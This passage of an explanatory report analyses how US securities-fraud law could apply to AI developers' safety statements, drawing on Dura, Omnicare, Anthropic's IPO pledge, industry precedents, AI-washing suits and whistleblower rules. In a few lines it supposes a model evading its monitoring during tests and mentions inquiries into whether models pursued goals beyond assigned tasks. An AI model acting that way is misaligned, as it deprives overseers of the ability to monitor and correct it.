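The Supreme Court explained in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price for a share is not yet a loss. Suppose a false test result adds $10 to the price of a share that an investor buys at $126. If she sells at $90 after a general slump in AI shares, while everyone still believes the result, she has no claim, because her buyer also overpaid. If she still holds the share when the truth comes out, and the price falls by $10 because of that news, she can claim up to $10.

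The 1995 statute also limits damages to the difference between what she paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth came out. If the shares average $120 over that period, she can claim only $6. Investors must sue under Rule 10b-5 within two years of when they discovered the fraud or should have discovered it, and within five years of the fraud itself.

### Which rule applies to which kind of statement

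*Statements of fact and test results* are the easiest to prove false, but a selective account of true results can also be fraudulent. Arena Pharmaceuticals told investors that animal studies supported the safety of its weight-loss drug, without mentioning that some rats had developed tumours and that US regulators had asked for regular updates. The Ninth Circuit revived the investors' suit in *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016), because a company that cites its animal studies as evidence of safety must not hide an unfavourable one. Arena later settled for $24 million.

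A developer that honestly described a badly designed safety test could argue that the poor design did not make its statement fraudulent. In 2008 the drug company Elan called early results for an Alzheimer's drug encouraging, although the trial had missed its main targets and the encouraging figures came from analyses that researchers chose afterwards. Its shares fell sharply when investors saw the full results. An appeals court rejected the investors' claims in 2013 because a dispute over how to analyse a trial is not by itself fraud.

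*Opinions.* Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued it, alleging that some of them involved illegal kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still be actionable if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading. As an example of a misleading omission, the Court described a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but the Ninth Circuit applies the same test under Rule 10b-5.

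A company that expresses optimism does not have to mention every fact against it. The drug company Sanofi said it was optimistic that regulators would approve a treatment for multiple sclerosis, but did not disclose that the regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. Investors sued, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because experienced investors expect regulators and companies to argue about trial design. A developer whose outside evaluators had criticised its methods could cite this case, though investors know much less about what evaluators normally say in private.

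*Puffery* is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Amodei's remark that an obsession with safety has been in Anthropic's DNA from the start probably qualifies. In the Google+ case, the Ninth Circuit allowed claims over Alphabet's risk factors but treated its general statements about its commitment to privacy as puffery. Puffery protects even a speaker who knows the praise is undeserved, because investors should not have relied on it.

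*Forecasts and plans.* The 1995 statute gives reporting companies and their executives a safe harbour against private suits over forward-looking statements, including management's plans for its products. The safe harbour applies if the speaker identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also applies without warnings if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, and proving recklessness is not enough. Executives speaking in public can meet the warning requirement by saying that actual results may differ and referring listeners to a written document that contains the warnings.

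In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied the safe harbour to Tesla's statements that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, although production was far behind. The judges treated "on track" as part of the goal. The safe harbour would not have covered a more specific statement of present fact, such as a claim that a particular production line was already running.

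The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer, or those in financial statements prepared under American accounting rules. A company that has recently violated anti-fraud rules may also lose its protection. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can sue over a forecast even when private investors cannot.

### Three sentences put to the test

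This statement is invented but resembles what developers publish: "In 10,000 test runs, the model stayed within its permissions 99.7 per cent of the time." That means 30 failures. Suppose the developer ran 12,000 tests and left out 2,000, including 500 failures. The true failure rate would be 530 in 12,000, or 4.4 per cent, nearly 15 times the published rate. The statement is literally true of the 10,000 runs, so investors would have to prove that it was a half-truth.

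Investors would need to show why the developer dropped the other runs. If the testing software had crashed, the omission may be innocent. If a manager removed them because the model had done badly, and the executives who approved the publication knew this, investors would have both a misleading statement and scienter. They would then have to show that the 99.7 per cent figure raised the share price. The developer's strongest defence is that the figure was accurate for the test the developer described. That defence is much stronger if the developer also published how it chose the runs.

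The second sentence, "we rate the risk low", is an opinion, so under *Omnicare* a later accident would not be enough to show fraud. Investors would have a stronger case with evidence that the safety team had rated the risk "moderate" and an executive had changed the word before release, or that the developer had never run the tests that such a rating normally depends on. Evidence that one employee disagreed would probably not be enough, because people often disagree about matters of opinion.

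If the developer's policy defines "low" to mean, for example, that no model has evaded its monitoring in any test, the sentence also makes a factual claim, and one known evasion would make that claim false. Without such a definition, the developer's strongest defence is that the sentence was an honest opinion with a reasonable basis. The developer can also cite its warnings about the limits of its tests, provided it did not know that the tests had failed to detect dangerous behaviour.

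The third is Amodei's first-day promise. Huamani quotes him as saying, "to state it unequivocally", that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. A broken promise is not fraud if the speaker meant to keep it. Investors would have to prove that on 19 November Amodei did not intend to keep the promise, or knew that the company would not. A launch date that the board had fixed regardless of test results would be strong evidence.

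Anthropic could not safely count on the safe harbour, because a court could easily consider Amodei's promise to have been made in connection with the company's initial public offering. He made it on the first day of trading, the morning after the company had priced its shares. An older defence called "bespeaks caution", which judges developed before 1995, also protects forecasts that come with specific warnings, and it has no exception for initial public offerings. NPR quotes Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that there can be "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate. That warning covers the risk that a careful company might fail, but not the risk that the company might decide not to wait.

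The promise also omits the exception that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes for times when rivals are close, so an investor could argue that Amodei had misdescribed the policy. But Anthropic had already published the policy, and it had been widely reported, which makes it hard for investors to claim that the company deceived them about it.

The strongest defence is that the promise is too vague to prove false, since Amodei did not specify a test that a model must pass. Anthropic also announced its training delay 11 days later. That makes it harder to argue that he never meant to slow down, although Anthropic may have decided on the delay before it filed the S-1.

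Investors would also struggle to show a loss. A believable promise to go slowly lowers the hazard rate but postpones revenue, so it could have lowered Anthropic's share price. If investors then learned that the company was not slowing down, the price might rise. They would probably lose money only if a model that Anthropic had rushed caused an accident, and they would then have to separate the effect of the broken promise from the damage done by the accident.

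### Safety claims in other industries

Companies in older industries have also reassured investors about dangerous products. The table gives five cases and what followed from them.

| Company | What it told the public | What contradicted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | After the first of two crashes that killed 346 people in total, it called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | An internal review had found a safety problem in the flight-control software, and Boeing was already redesigning it | Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022, and its former chief executive paid $1 million |
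| BP | After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, it said that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking | Its internal estimates ran as high as 146,000 barrels | BP paid the SEC $525 million in 2012 and settled with investors for $175 million in 2016 |
| Vale | It said that auditors had certified all its dams as stable | The SEC alleged that it had manipulated the audits. A dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people | Vale paid $55.9 million to settle with the SEC in 2023 |
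| Tesla | It praised the safety and progress of its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems | Investors pointed to crashes, official investigations and a recall | A judge dismissed the investors' suit in 2024 |
| General Motors | It called its Cruise robotaxis "driverless" and "safer than human drivers" | Investors alleged that the cars needed much more human help than the company admitted | A judge dismissed some claims and let the one about human oversight proceed |

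Boeing's statement might have been puffery in an ordinary advertisement, but Boeing made it in a press release about a crash, when investors wanted to know whether the aircraft had a fault. The company had already found one. The SEC accused Boeing only of negligence, which is enough under some of the provisions that the SEC enforces but not for a private claim under Rule 10b-5. The SEC also does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. Boeing settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court had to decide whether the statement was too vague. In 2022, a separate class action by investors survived Boeing's motion to dismiss, at least in part.

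BP's investors did much better with their claims about the spill than with their claims about safety procedures. Those who bought shares after the explosion could compare the 5,000-barrel figure with BP's own estimates. Those who had bought earlier said BP had misled them about its safety procedures, for example by implying that its new safety system covered rigs it hired from contractors. They wanted compensation for the whole fall in BP's share price after the disaster. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let them sue as a class on that basis, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

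The difference between those two losses can be large. Suppose the hypothetical AI company worth $125 billion hides that its hazard rate is 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Its true value is 10 / 0.085 = $117.6 billion, so investors overpay by $7.4 billion. If an accident then destroys half the company's value, they lose $62.5 billion. The lie accounts for only $7.4 billion of that, unless the investors can show that they would not have bought the shares at all.

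In the Tesla case, the judge found that the investors had not adequately shown that the company's statements were false or that Elon Musk, its chief executive, knew they were. Some of the statements also concerned future plans. In 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million in a case brought by the family of a person killed in a crash involving Autopilot. The family did not have to prove that anyone had deceived investors.

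Shah, Riper and Nasta describe the General Motors ruling in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*. The surviving claim concerned how the cars worked at the time, so the investors could test it against the company's records. Cruise also paid American authorities about $2 million because its reports of an October 2023 accident omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

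The successful claims mainly have in common that someone inside the company could have checked the statement against a record on the day it was made. BP, for example, had flow estimates, and Vale had audits. A statement such as "safer than human drivers" is harder to check, though it sounds equally factual, because its truth depends on which drivers, roads and accidents one counts. Timing also matters a great deal, because a reassurance given just after an accident addresses a specific question. Investors are therefore more likely to rely on it, and executives are more likely to have seen the internal evidence.

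Repetition can turn a general claim into a material one. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety was its priority and cited its low rate of injuries. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. The judge in the investors' suit refused to treat the safety statements as puffery, and the case settled for $265 million. Anthropic presents safety as a central reason to trust the company, so it would find it harder than Meta or Microsoft to argue that investors should have ignored its safety statements.

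Anthropic said it found no evidence that models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks in its cybersecurity incidents. This statement has several of the features that caused trouble for Boeing. It reassures readers after an accident and describes the result of an internal investigation. Nothing public suggests that the investigators found evidence of models pursuing such goals, but if they had, an investor would have a much stronger case than one based on the first-day promise.

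### Class actions over AI

Lawsuits over what listed companies say about AI have increased quickly. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) gives counts by Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks such cases with Stanford Law School: seven class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. NERA, another consultancy, counted 18 in that half-year, and the law blog The D&O Diary had counted 24 by the end of September. The totals differ because the people counting have to decide which cases are about AI. On any of these counts, 2026 has already matched 2025 or will soon pass it.

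The companies involved are often very large. AI cases accounted for 73 per cent of "disclosure dollar loss" in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Disclosure dollar loss is the fall in companies' market value at the end of the period each suit covers. It includes falls with causes other than the alleged fraud, so it is much larger than the damages investors could expect to win.

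Shah and colleagues classified 51 AI-related class actions filed between 2020 and 2025. Thirty-three alleged AI washing, including one that accused Apple of advertising a smarter version of Siri before it had a working prototype. Eighteen included claims that a company had hidden risks or limitations of its AI, and six concerned systems that had failed. Some suits fell into more than one group. In 2026 investors also sued over the cost of AI, and one of these cases concerned Oracle's spending on infrastructure.

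Few of these investors have won anything so far. By mid-2026, courts had dismissed 16 of the 65 AI cases filed since 2022 and only four had settled, according to Mondaq's *Securities Class Actions In 2026* (2026), which uses NERA's figures. Most of the rest were still pending. In August, a judge in New York dismissed claims that TELUS International had exaggerated its AI capabilities, because the company did have such capabilities and the investors had not identified a specific false claim about a product. In a suit against the software company C3.ai, the fraud claims failed and only a narrow claim about its offering documents survived. Legal 500 reports both rulings.

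Shah and colleagues, who started from an earlier year and used their own definition of an AI case, found eight settlements by January 2026. The median settlement was about $4 million and the average was $33 million. One company, TuSimple, paid $189 million, 72 per cent of the total.

The TuSimple case is also the closest precedent for a safety suit against an AI developer. One of the self-driving lorries the company was developing swerved into a concrete barrier on an Arizona motorway in April 2022. Investors accused TuSimple of overstating its commitment to safety, rushing its tests to beat larger competitors and ignoring employees who raised concerns. Critics make much the same accusations against frontier developers. But TuSimple settled before a trial, and the case came to include claims about undisclosed dealings with another company, so it is not known how much of the $189 million was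 for the safety claims.

In another settlement, Evolv Technologies asked a court in April 2026 to approve a $15 million payment to investors who had accused it of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons and of recording revenue improperly.

Private suits may matter more in the next few years because the SEC appears to have become less active. Legal 500 cites a report that the agency has stepped back from AI-washing cases under its chairman, Paul Atkins. Most of the money in the Boeing, BP and Vale settlements listed above went to the SEC. If it brings fewer such cases, investors will more often have to prove scienter, reliance and loss themselves.

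### Suits against frontier developers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a securities suit over a frontier developer's statements about AI safety. Investors have sued several of these companies or their executives over other matters, and other people have sued over AI safety under different laws.

Microsoft faced two shareholder suits concerning AI in 2026. A Michigan pension fund filed the first on 12 June, according to CNA's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* (2026). The fund alleges that Microsoft concealed how much the growth of Azure, its cloud division, was slowing and how many billions it would have to invest in computing for AI. Microsoft's shares fell 10 per cent on 29 January, after it reported quarterly results, and the fall cost shareholders about $357 billion.

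That suit also covers Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. *MSFT Class Notice* (2026), published by Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, a law firm seeking investors to join the case, says Microsoft praised Copilot's abilities while serious faults were driving users away. The second suit, described in Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, alleges that executives boasted about AI products and the partnership with OpenAI while Microsoft broke copyright law to train its models and fell behind other developers. Neither description mentions a false claim that a model was safe.

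An investor case against Alphabet directly concerns a frontier model. Glancy Law's *Alphabet Inc* (2026), another law firm's notice, covers people who bought shares between 19 May and 28 October 2026. It refers to a report in July that Google was months behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro, its most powerful model. The complaint is about lateness, but a company that postpones a model for safety reasons could face a similar suit if it keeps telling investors that the model is on schedule.

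Meta's executives face a suit about the safety of children on its social networks. Berg (2026) reports in *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* that shareholder Matt Eisner filed it on 17 November, a few months after the company agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state authorities. Eisner says that misleading statements inflated the share price and made Meta overpay when it bought back its own shares. A judge dismissed a similar suit of his in October 2024 because he had not adequately shown that the alleged omissions caused an economic loss, according to Playtech.ro's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026).

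Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that SpaceX's offering terms prohibit shareholder class actions and send shareholders' disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court. Lawyers expect investors to challenge these terms, which no court has tested. If courts uphold them, an investor with a $500 loss would have little reason to pursue a claim alone, though thousands of separate arbitrations could be expensive for SpaceX.

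Shortly before that offering, a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX, saying that xAI had dismissed him for raising concerns about Grok. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports his allegation that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and that Musk had to intervene. The suit is an employment dispute, and the allegations are unproven. But if SpaceX had assured investors that safety came first, they would need testimony like Kim's, which could show what executives knew when they spoke.

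Anthropic is a defendant in at least two suits about AI safety, neither under securities law. In one, subscribers to AI services say that the developers' agreement in September to slow down broke antitrust law, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The other is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four organisations filed in California against five developers after the year's incidents with autonomous agents.

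The lack of securities suits is weak evidence that the developers' safety statements were accurate. Lawyers usually sue after a share price falls sharply and they can connect the fall to a revelation, and no listed developer's shares have yet fallen sharply for a reason that was clearly about the safety of its models. Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days by the close on 4 December and were well above the offer price. Someone who paid $111.50 at the opening and sold at $73.85 on 25 November lost $37.65 a share, but would still have to identify a false statement and show that the truth about it had come out before the sale.

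## What changes in law when the developer is private

OpenAI has no listed shares, but investors can still sue it for securities fraud. The statute behind Rule 10b-5 covers "any security registered on a national securities exchange or any security not so registered", so the rule applies to a private funding round as well as to trading on Nasdaq. Investors in a private company must prove the same elements, including scienter, and meet the same strict pleading standard.

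The rule also covers convertible notes, which courts generally treat as securities when lenders buy them as an investment. It covers employee share options too, since the Ninth Circuit treated granting them as a sale of securities in *Falkowski v. Imation* (2002).

Secondary sales can also lead to fraud charges. CNA's *US charges two former Linqto CEOs over $450 million 'pre-IPO' fraud scheme* reports that in September 2026 prosecutors charged William Sarris, who founded Linqto, an online platform for investing in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX before they listed. Prosecutors say he promised more than 13,000 investors market prices but added markups that sometimes exceeded 200 per cent. Sarris denies the charges, while his successor as chief executive has pleaded guilty. None of the alleged lies came from the developers, so buyers of existing shares also have to check the seller's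 statements.

People who invest indirectly may be unable to sue the developer. In 2021 the chief executive of Lucid, then a private maker of electric cars, gave an optimistic production forecast on television. Investors bought shares in a listed shell company that was expected to merge with Lucid, and sued when the forecast proved far too high. The Ninth Circuit rejected their suit in 2024 because they had bought the shell's shares, not Lucid's. By the same reasoning, SoftBank's shareholders would be unable to sue OpenAI over its safety statements. People who bought into a special purpose vehicle might also be unable to sue, although the vehicle itself could if it had bought the developer's shares.

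### Private and listed developers compared

| Point of law | Listed developer | Private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Annual and quarterly reports, and Form 8-K for certain events | None, unless it has 2,000 shareholders of record (500 if they are not wealthy or professional investors), leaving out staff who got shares as pay |
| Errors in an offering document | Section 11 claim without proof of intent, if the company registered the shares | No Section 11 claim without a registered offering. The similar claim for errors in a prospectus does not cover private sales either (*Gustafson v. Alloyd*, 1995) |
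| Reliance on a public statement | Courts presume it if the market is efficient | Each investor usually has to prove it |
| Forecasts and plans | Statutory safe harbour, except in initial public offerings and tender offers | No statutory safe harbour, only the older "bespeaks caution" defence |
| Telling some investors more than others | Regulation FD restricts it | Regulation FD does not apply |
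| Promises in the contract | None for someone who buys on an exchange | Large investors often negotiate warranties |

A warranty is a promise in a contract that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the investor can claim damages without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Large investors can therefore get some of the protection that Section 11 gives the public, but only for the statements they thought to include in the contract. An employee who accepts shares as pay rarely has the bargaining power to demand one.

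### A fund that relied on a blog post

Suppose a private developer writes in a public blog post that an outside laboratory tests every model before release. A fund then invests $1 billion at a valuation of $125 billion. The laboratory never tested two of the last five models. The company's higher hazard rate makes it worth only $117.6 billion, so the fund has overpaid by about $59 million.

If the shares were listed, a buyer who hadn't read the post might still win by having relied on the market price. In a class action, a jury found that Elon Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by posting that his takeover was "temporarily on hold". One of the shareholders' lawyers puts the possible damages at $2.6 billion. Musk is appealing, partly on the ground that many class members probably did not rely on his post, according to *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud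 verdict* (2026). The fund has no market price to rely on, so it needs evidence that the blog post influenced its decision, such as an internal memo citing the outside testing as a reason to accept the valuation.

The fund must also show that it was reasonable to rely on the post. Before investing, it received confidential documents from the developer. If these included the laboratory's list of tested models, with two models plainly missing, a court would probably hold that the fund should have believed the list over the post. The fund's argument would be stronger if the list was buried among thousands of files, and much stronger if the documents repeated the false claim.

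Courts expect professional investors to protect themselves. In *Emergent Capital v. Stonepath* (2003), an investor claimed that an internet company had overstated how much it had invested in a start-up. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that claim because an experienced investor should have had such an important figure written into the contract.

The fund has also signed a non-reliance clause, saying that it relied only on the statements in the contract. The 1934 statute voids any agreement to waive its protections, and appeals courts disagree about whether a non-reliance clause is such a waiver. The Seventh Circuit has treated a written denial of reliance as decisive, while the Third Circuit treats it as evidence, which the investor can try to rebut. The Third Circuit's approach fits the statute better, because a clause that defeats every claim works as a waiver whatever its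 wording. But a fund with its own lawyers has little ground to object if a court holds it to a statement it signed.

In 2011, the Ninth Circuit enforced a broader kind of clause, a release of all claims against Facebook. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss had accepted shares in Facebook, then private, to settle a lawsuit. They said they had valued the shares at $35.90 each, based on what Microsoft had recently paid for shares with special rights. Facebook had not told them about a valuation that put its ordinary shares at $8.88. The court held them to the settlement and pointed out that they had negotiated with a team of lawyers.

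The fund would have avoided most of these problems if its contract had included a warranty that an outside laboratory had tested every released model. Delaware courts, which often hear disputes over such contracts, generally enforce non-reliance clauses but do not let a seller escape liability for lies in the contract itself.

Investors can also sue under California's securities law. Someone who buys directly from a company that made a misleading statement does not have to prove reliance or scienter, and a contract cannot waive the right to sue. The company can defend itself by proving that the buyer knew the truth, or that it took reasonable care and did not know the statement was false. The laboratory's list would therefore still help the developer, but the developer would have to prove that the fund had understood what was missing.

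### An employee who sells in a tender offer

Private developers often pay staff partly in shares, and Rule 701 lets them do so without registering those shares with the SEC. A company that sells staff more than $10 million of securities in 12 months under this rule must first give them recent financial statements and a description of the investment's risks. Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, paid the SEC a $160,000 penalty in 2018 for issuing about $14 million of options without providing this information. OpenAI is probably well above the $10 million threshold, so its employees may have seen a description of its safety risks that outsiders cannot read.

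Rule 701 applies when staff acquire shares from the company, so it does little to help those selling them. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, OpenAI was planning a tender offer in June 2026 at its March valuation of $852 billion. By September it wanted new investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more, at least 64 per cent higher. Anyone who sold at the June price would have reason to ask what the company knew when it set that price.

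A seller loses money when the company looks worse than it is, so misleading warnings are more dangerous to sellers than misleading reassurances. Suppose the company worth $125 billion has one billion shares. In March it announces that a safety problem will delay all its cash flows by a year, which cuts its value to $113.6 billion. Its engineers solve the problem in May, but the company doesn't announce this, and in June it buys shares from its staff at $113.60. An employee who sells 10,000 shares gives up $11.40 on each, or $114,000 in total.

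The March announcement was true, so the employee's case depends on the company's later silence. Silence is usually not fraud, but a company that buys its own shares must, like any other insider, disclose material facts or not trade. The employee may not have to prove reliance, because under *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972) courts presume it when someone with a duty to speak conceals a material fact. An engineer who helped solve the problem could not use this argument, because the company did not conceal the fact from that engineer.

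If an outside investor buys the shares and the company only organises the sale, the employee would need to show that something in the offer was misleading. A separate provision forbids misleading statements in any tender offer, whether the company is listed or private. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Varjabedian v. Emulex* (2018) that investors suing under that provision need only show negligence, while several other appeals courts require scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness). An employee in California therefore has less to prove than one in New York.

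Employees have won cases against private companies that bought back their shares without disclosing important information. Timothy Finnerty sold shares back to his employer, the skincare company Stiefel Laboratories, in early 2009. A few months later, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to buy Stiefel for about four times as much per share. A jury awarded Finnerty $1.5 million because Stiefel had not told him it was exploring a sale, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2014.

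### Fraud cases against private companies

The SEC and federal prosecutors have brought many cases over false statements by private technology companies. *The First Real Test*, a memorandum by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies, describes the Theranos and Nate cases in the table.

| Company | Money involved | Alleged deception | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos (blood tests) | More than $700 million raised | It said its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but ran most tests on modified commercial machines | Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, paid the SEC $500,000 in 2018, gave up 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban as a director or officer. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors in 2022, and she received a prison sentence of more than 11 years |
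| HeadSpin (app testing) | $80 million raised | Its chief executive, Manish Lachwani, inflated its revenue and customer figures | He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received 18 months in prison and a $1 million fine. The company had removed him and compensated investors, and the SEC did not fine it |
| Joonko (AI recruitment) | At least $21 million raised | Its founder, Ilit Raz, allegedly invented customers and revenue and forged documents | The SEC and prosecutors charged her in June 2024. No trial or settlement appears to have been reported |
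| Nate (shopping app) | More than $40 million raised | Its founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly said that AI completed purchases when people did | The SEC and prosecutors charged him in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty |

The Theranos case shows that public statements can become part of a fraud on private investors. The SEC's complaint cited media articles as well as investor presentations, and Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, had included flattering press coverage in the material she sent to investors. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A different jury convicted the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of both.

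Saniger told an investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine" and claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 per cent, according to the charges. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and contractors in the Philippines, and later Romania, placed the orders by hand. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and prioritised investors' orders so that the app would seem to work. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a 2022 press report that people had handled between 60 and 100 per cent of transactions in 2021. Even 60 per cent would contradict a claim that the app worked without human help.

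*The Rise of AI Washing* (Saldamando and Villegas, 2025) prematurely lists the case among those that led to penalties. Quinn Emanuel reports that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond in mid-2026, with pretrial motions due in September and a conference before the judge on 5 November. No verdict, guilty plea or settlement appears to have been reported since. The SEC's separate civil suit moved more slowly because the agency had to deliver the papers to him in Spain. If either case reaches a verdict, it will be one of the first to test in court how far a founder can exaggerate what an AI product does.

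No frontier developer has faced such charges. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors. The board had dismissed Altman the previous November, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and reinstated him within days. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

### How safety claims compare with product claims

A claim about safety can be as easy to check as a claim about what a product does. If a developer said "Our filter blocked 97 per cent of attacks in last month's test", investigators could compare that figure with the company's own records, as they could with Saniger's success rate. In August 2026 a jury convicted the founder of a cryptocurrency start-up who had told investors that its automatic trading platform was already running (Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*).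 A developer that advertised a safeguard it had not yet built would be making the same kind of false statement.

Some product claims are already about safety. The SEC accused the former chief executive of Stimwave, which made pain-relief implants, of defrauding investors of about $41 million. It alleged that one component of the implant was a piece of plastic that did nothing, and that she falsely told investors the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the device.

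Vague allegations tend to fail in court, whether they concern an AI product's capabilities or its safety. National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes a suit against a listed software company whose AI products allegedly fell short of its public claims. The judge dismissed it, partly because the investors had not named any feature that failed to work as claimed. An investor who alleged only that a developer's safeguards were weaker than advertised would probably meet the same objection. The software company was also helped by a safe harbour for forecasts that carry warnings, which private developers lack.

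Safety claims are harder to prove false when they concern rare events. Thousands of orders can show how often a shopping app completes purchases without help. But a safeguard that stops all 1,000 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A single failure after release would not show that the developer had lied about the test. Scienter is harder to prove for the same reason. Saniger allegedly had a dashboard that showed how often the app needed help, while an AI developer may not know how often its safeguards will fail.

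### Employees who report to the SEC

Investors often need evidence from insiders to show that a company's statement was false. Saldamando and Villegas, whose firm represents investors, cite a suit in which former employees supported claims that software promoted as AI depended on manual labour. An employee of a private developer can also take such evidence to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

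Federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud to their managers. Employees of private companies generally lack that protection. The SEC programme protects them only once they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). State employment law may protect someone who complains internally, but an engineer at a private developer who wants the federal protection is safer writing to the SEC before confronting a manager.

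The SEC's whistleblower programme covers violations of securities law, not danger itself. If a developer openly tells its investors that a model is unsafe and releases it anyway, an alarmed employee may have nothing to report to the SEC.

Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The SEC did not have to show that the agreements had kept anyone from contacting it.

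In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff waive their right to SEC awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Two months earlier, after press reports, it had dropped terms under which departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company could lose vested shares. Altman said he was embarrassed by those terms and that OpenAI had never used them to take anyone's shares.

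Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman that August for evidence that the agreements had changed, and in 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report safety dangers. The SEC does not appear to have taken any action against OpenAI over the complaint. The allegations still matter when judging OpenAI's earlier safety statements. If former staff could have lost their shares for criticizing the company publicly, their silence is weak evidence that those statements were accurate.

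### Promises to donors

A donor to a developer buys no security and so has no claim under Rule 10b-5, even if the developer lied. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a non-profit. He sued in 2024, saying that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to keep it a non-profit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business.

At a hearing in January 2026, the judge said that a jury must decide whether Altman had made such a promise (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)). No jury decided this, because Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial to simplify the case (Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026)). Two of the 26 claims in his complaint remained: that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, which binds people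 to use a gift for its stated purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Each claim was in time only if the harm had occurred after a cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). Musk announced an appeal. Goldman notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and that Musk may have difficulty overturning it because the timing was a question of fact.

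The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about timing. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI made any promises or kept them. OpenAI had argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions. A donor who wants a safety promise to be enforceable should put it in a written gift agreement and sue soon after learning that the developer has broken it.

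State attorneys general can also enforce a charity's purpose, and they have more bargaining power than most donors. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the directors of OpenAI's business would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

### A draft S-1 that the public cannot read

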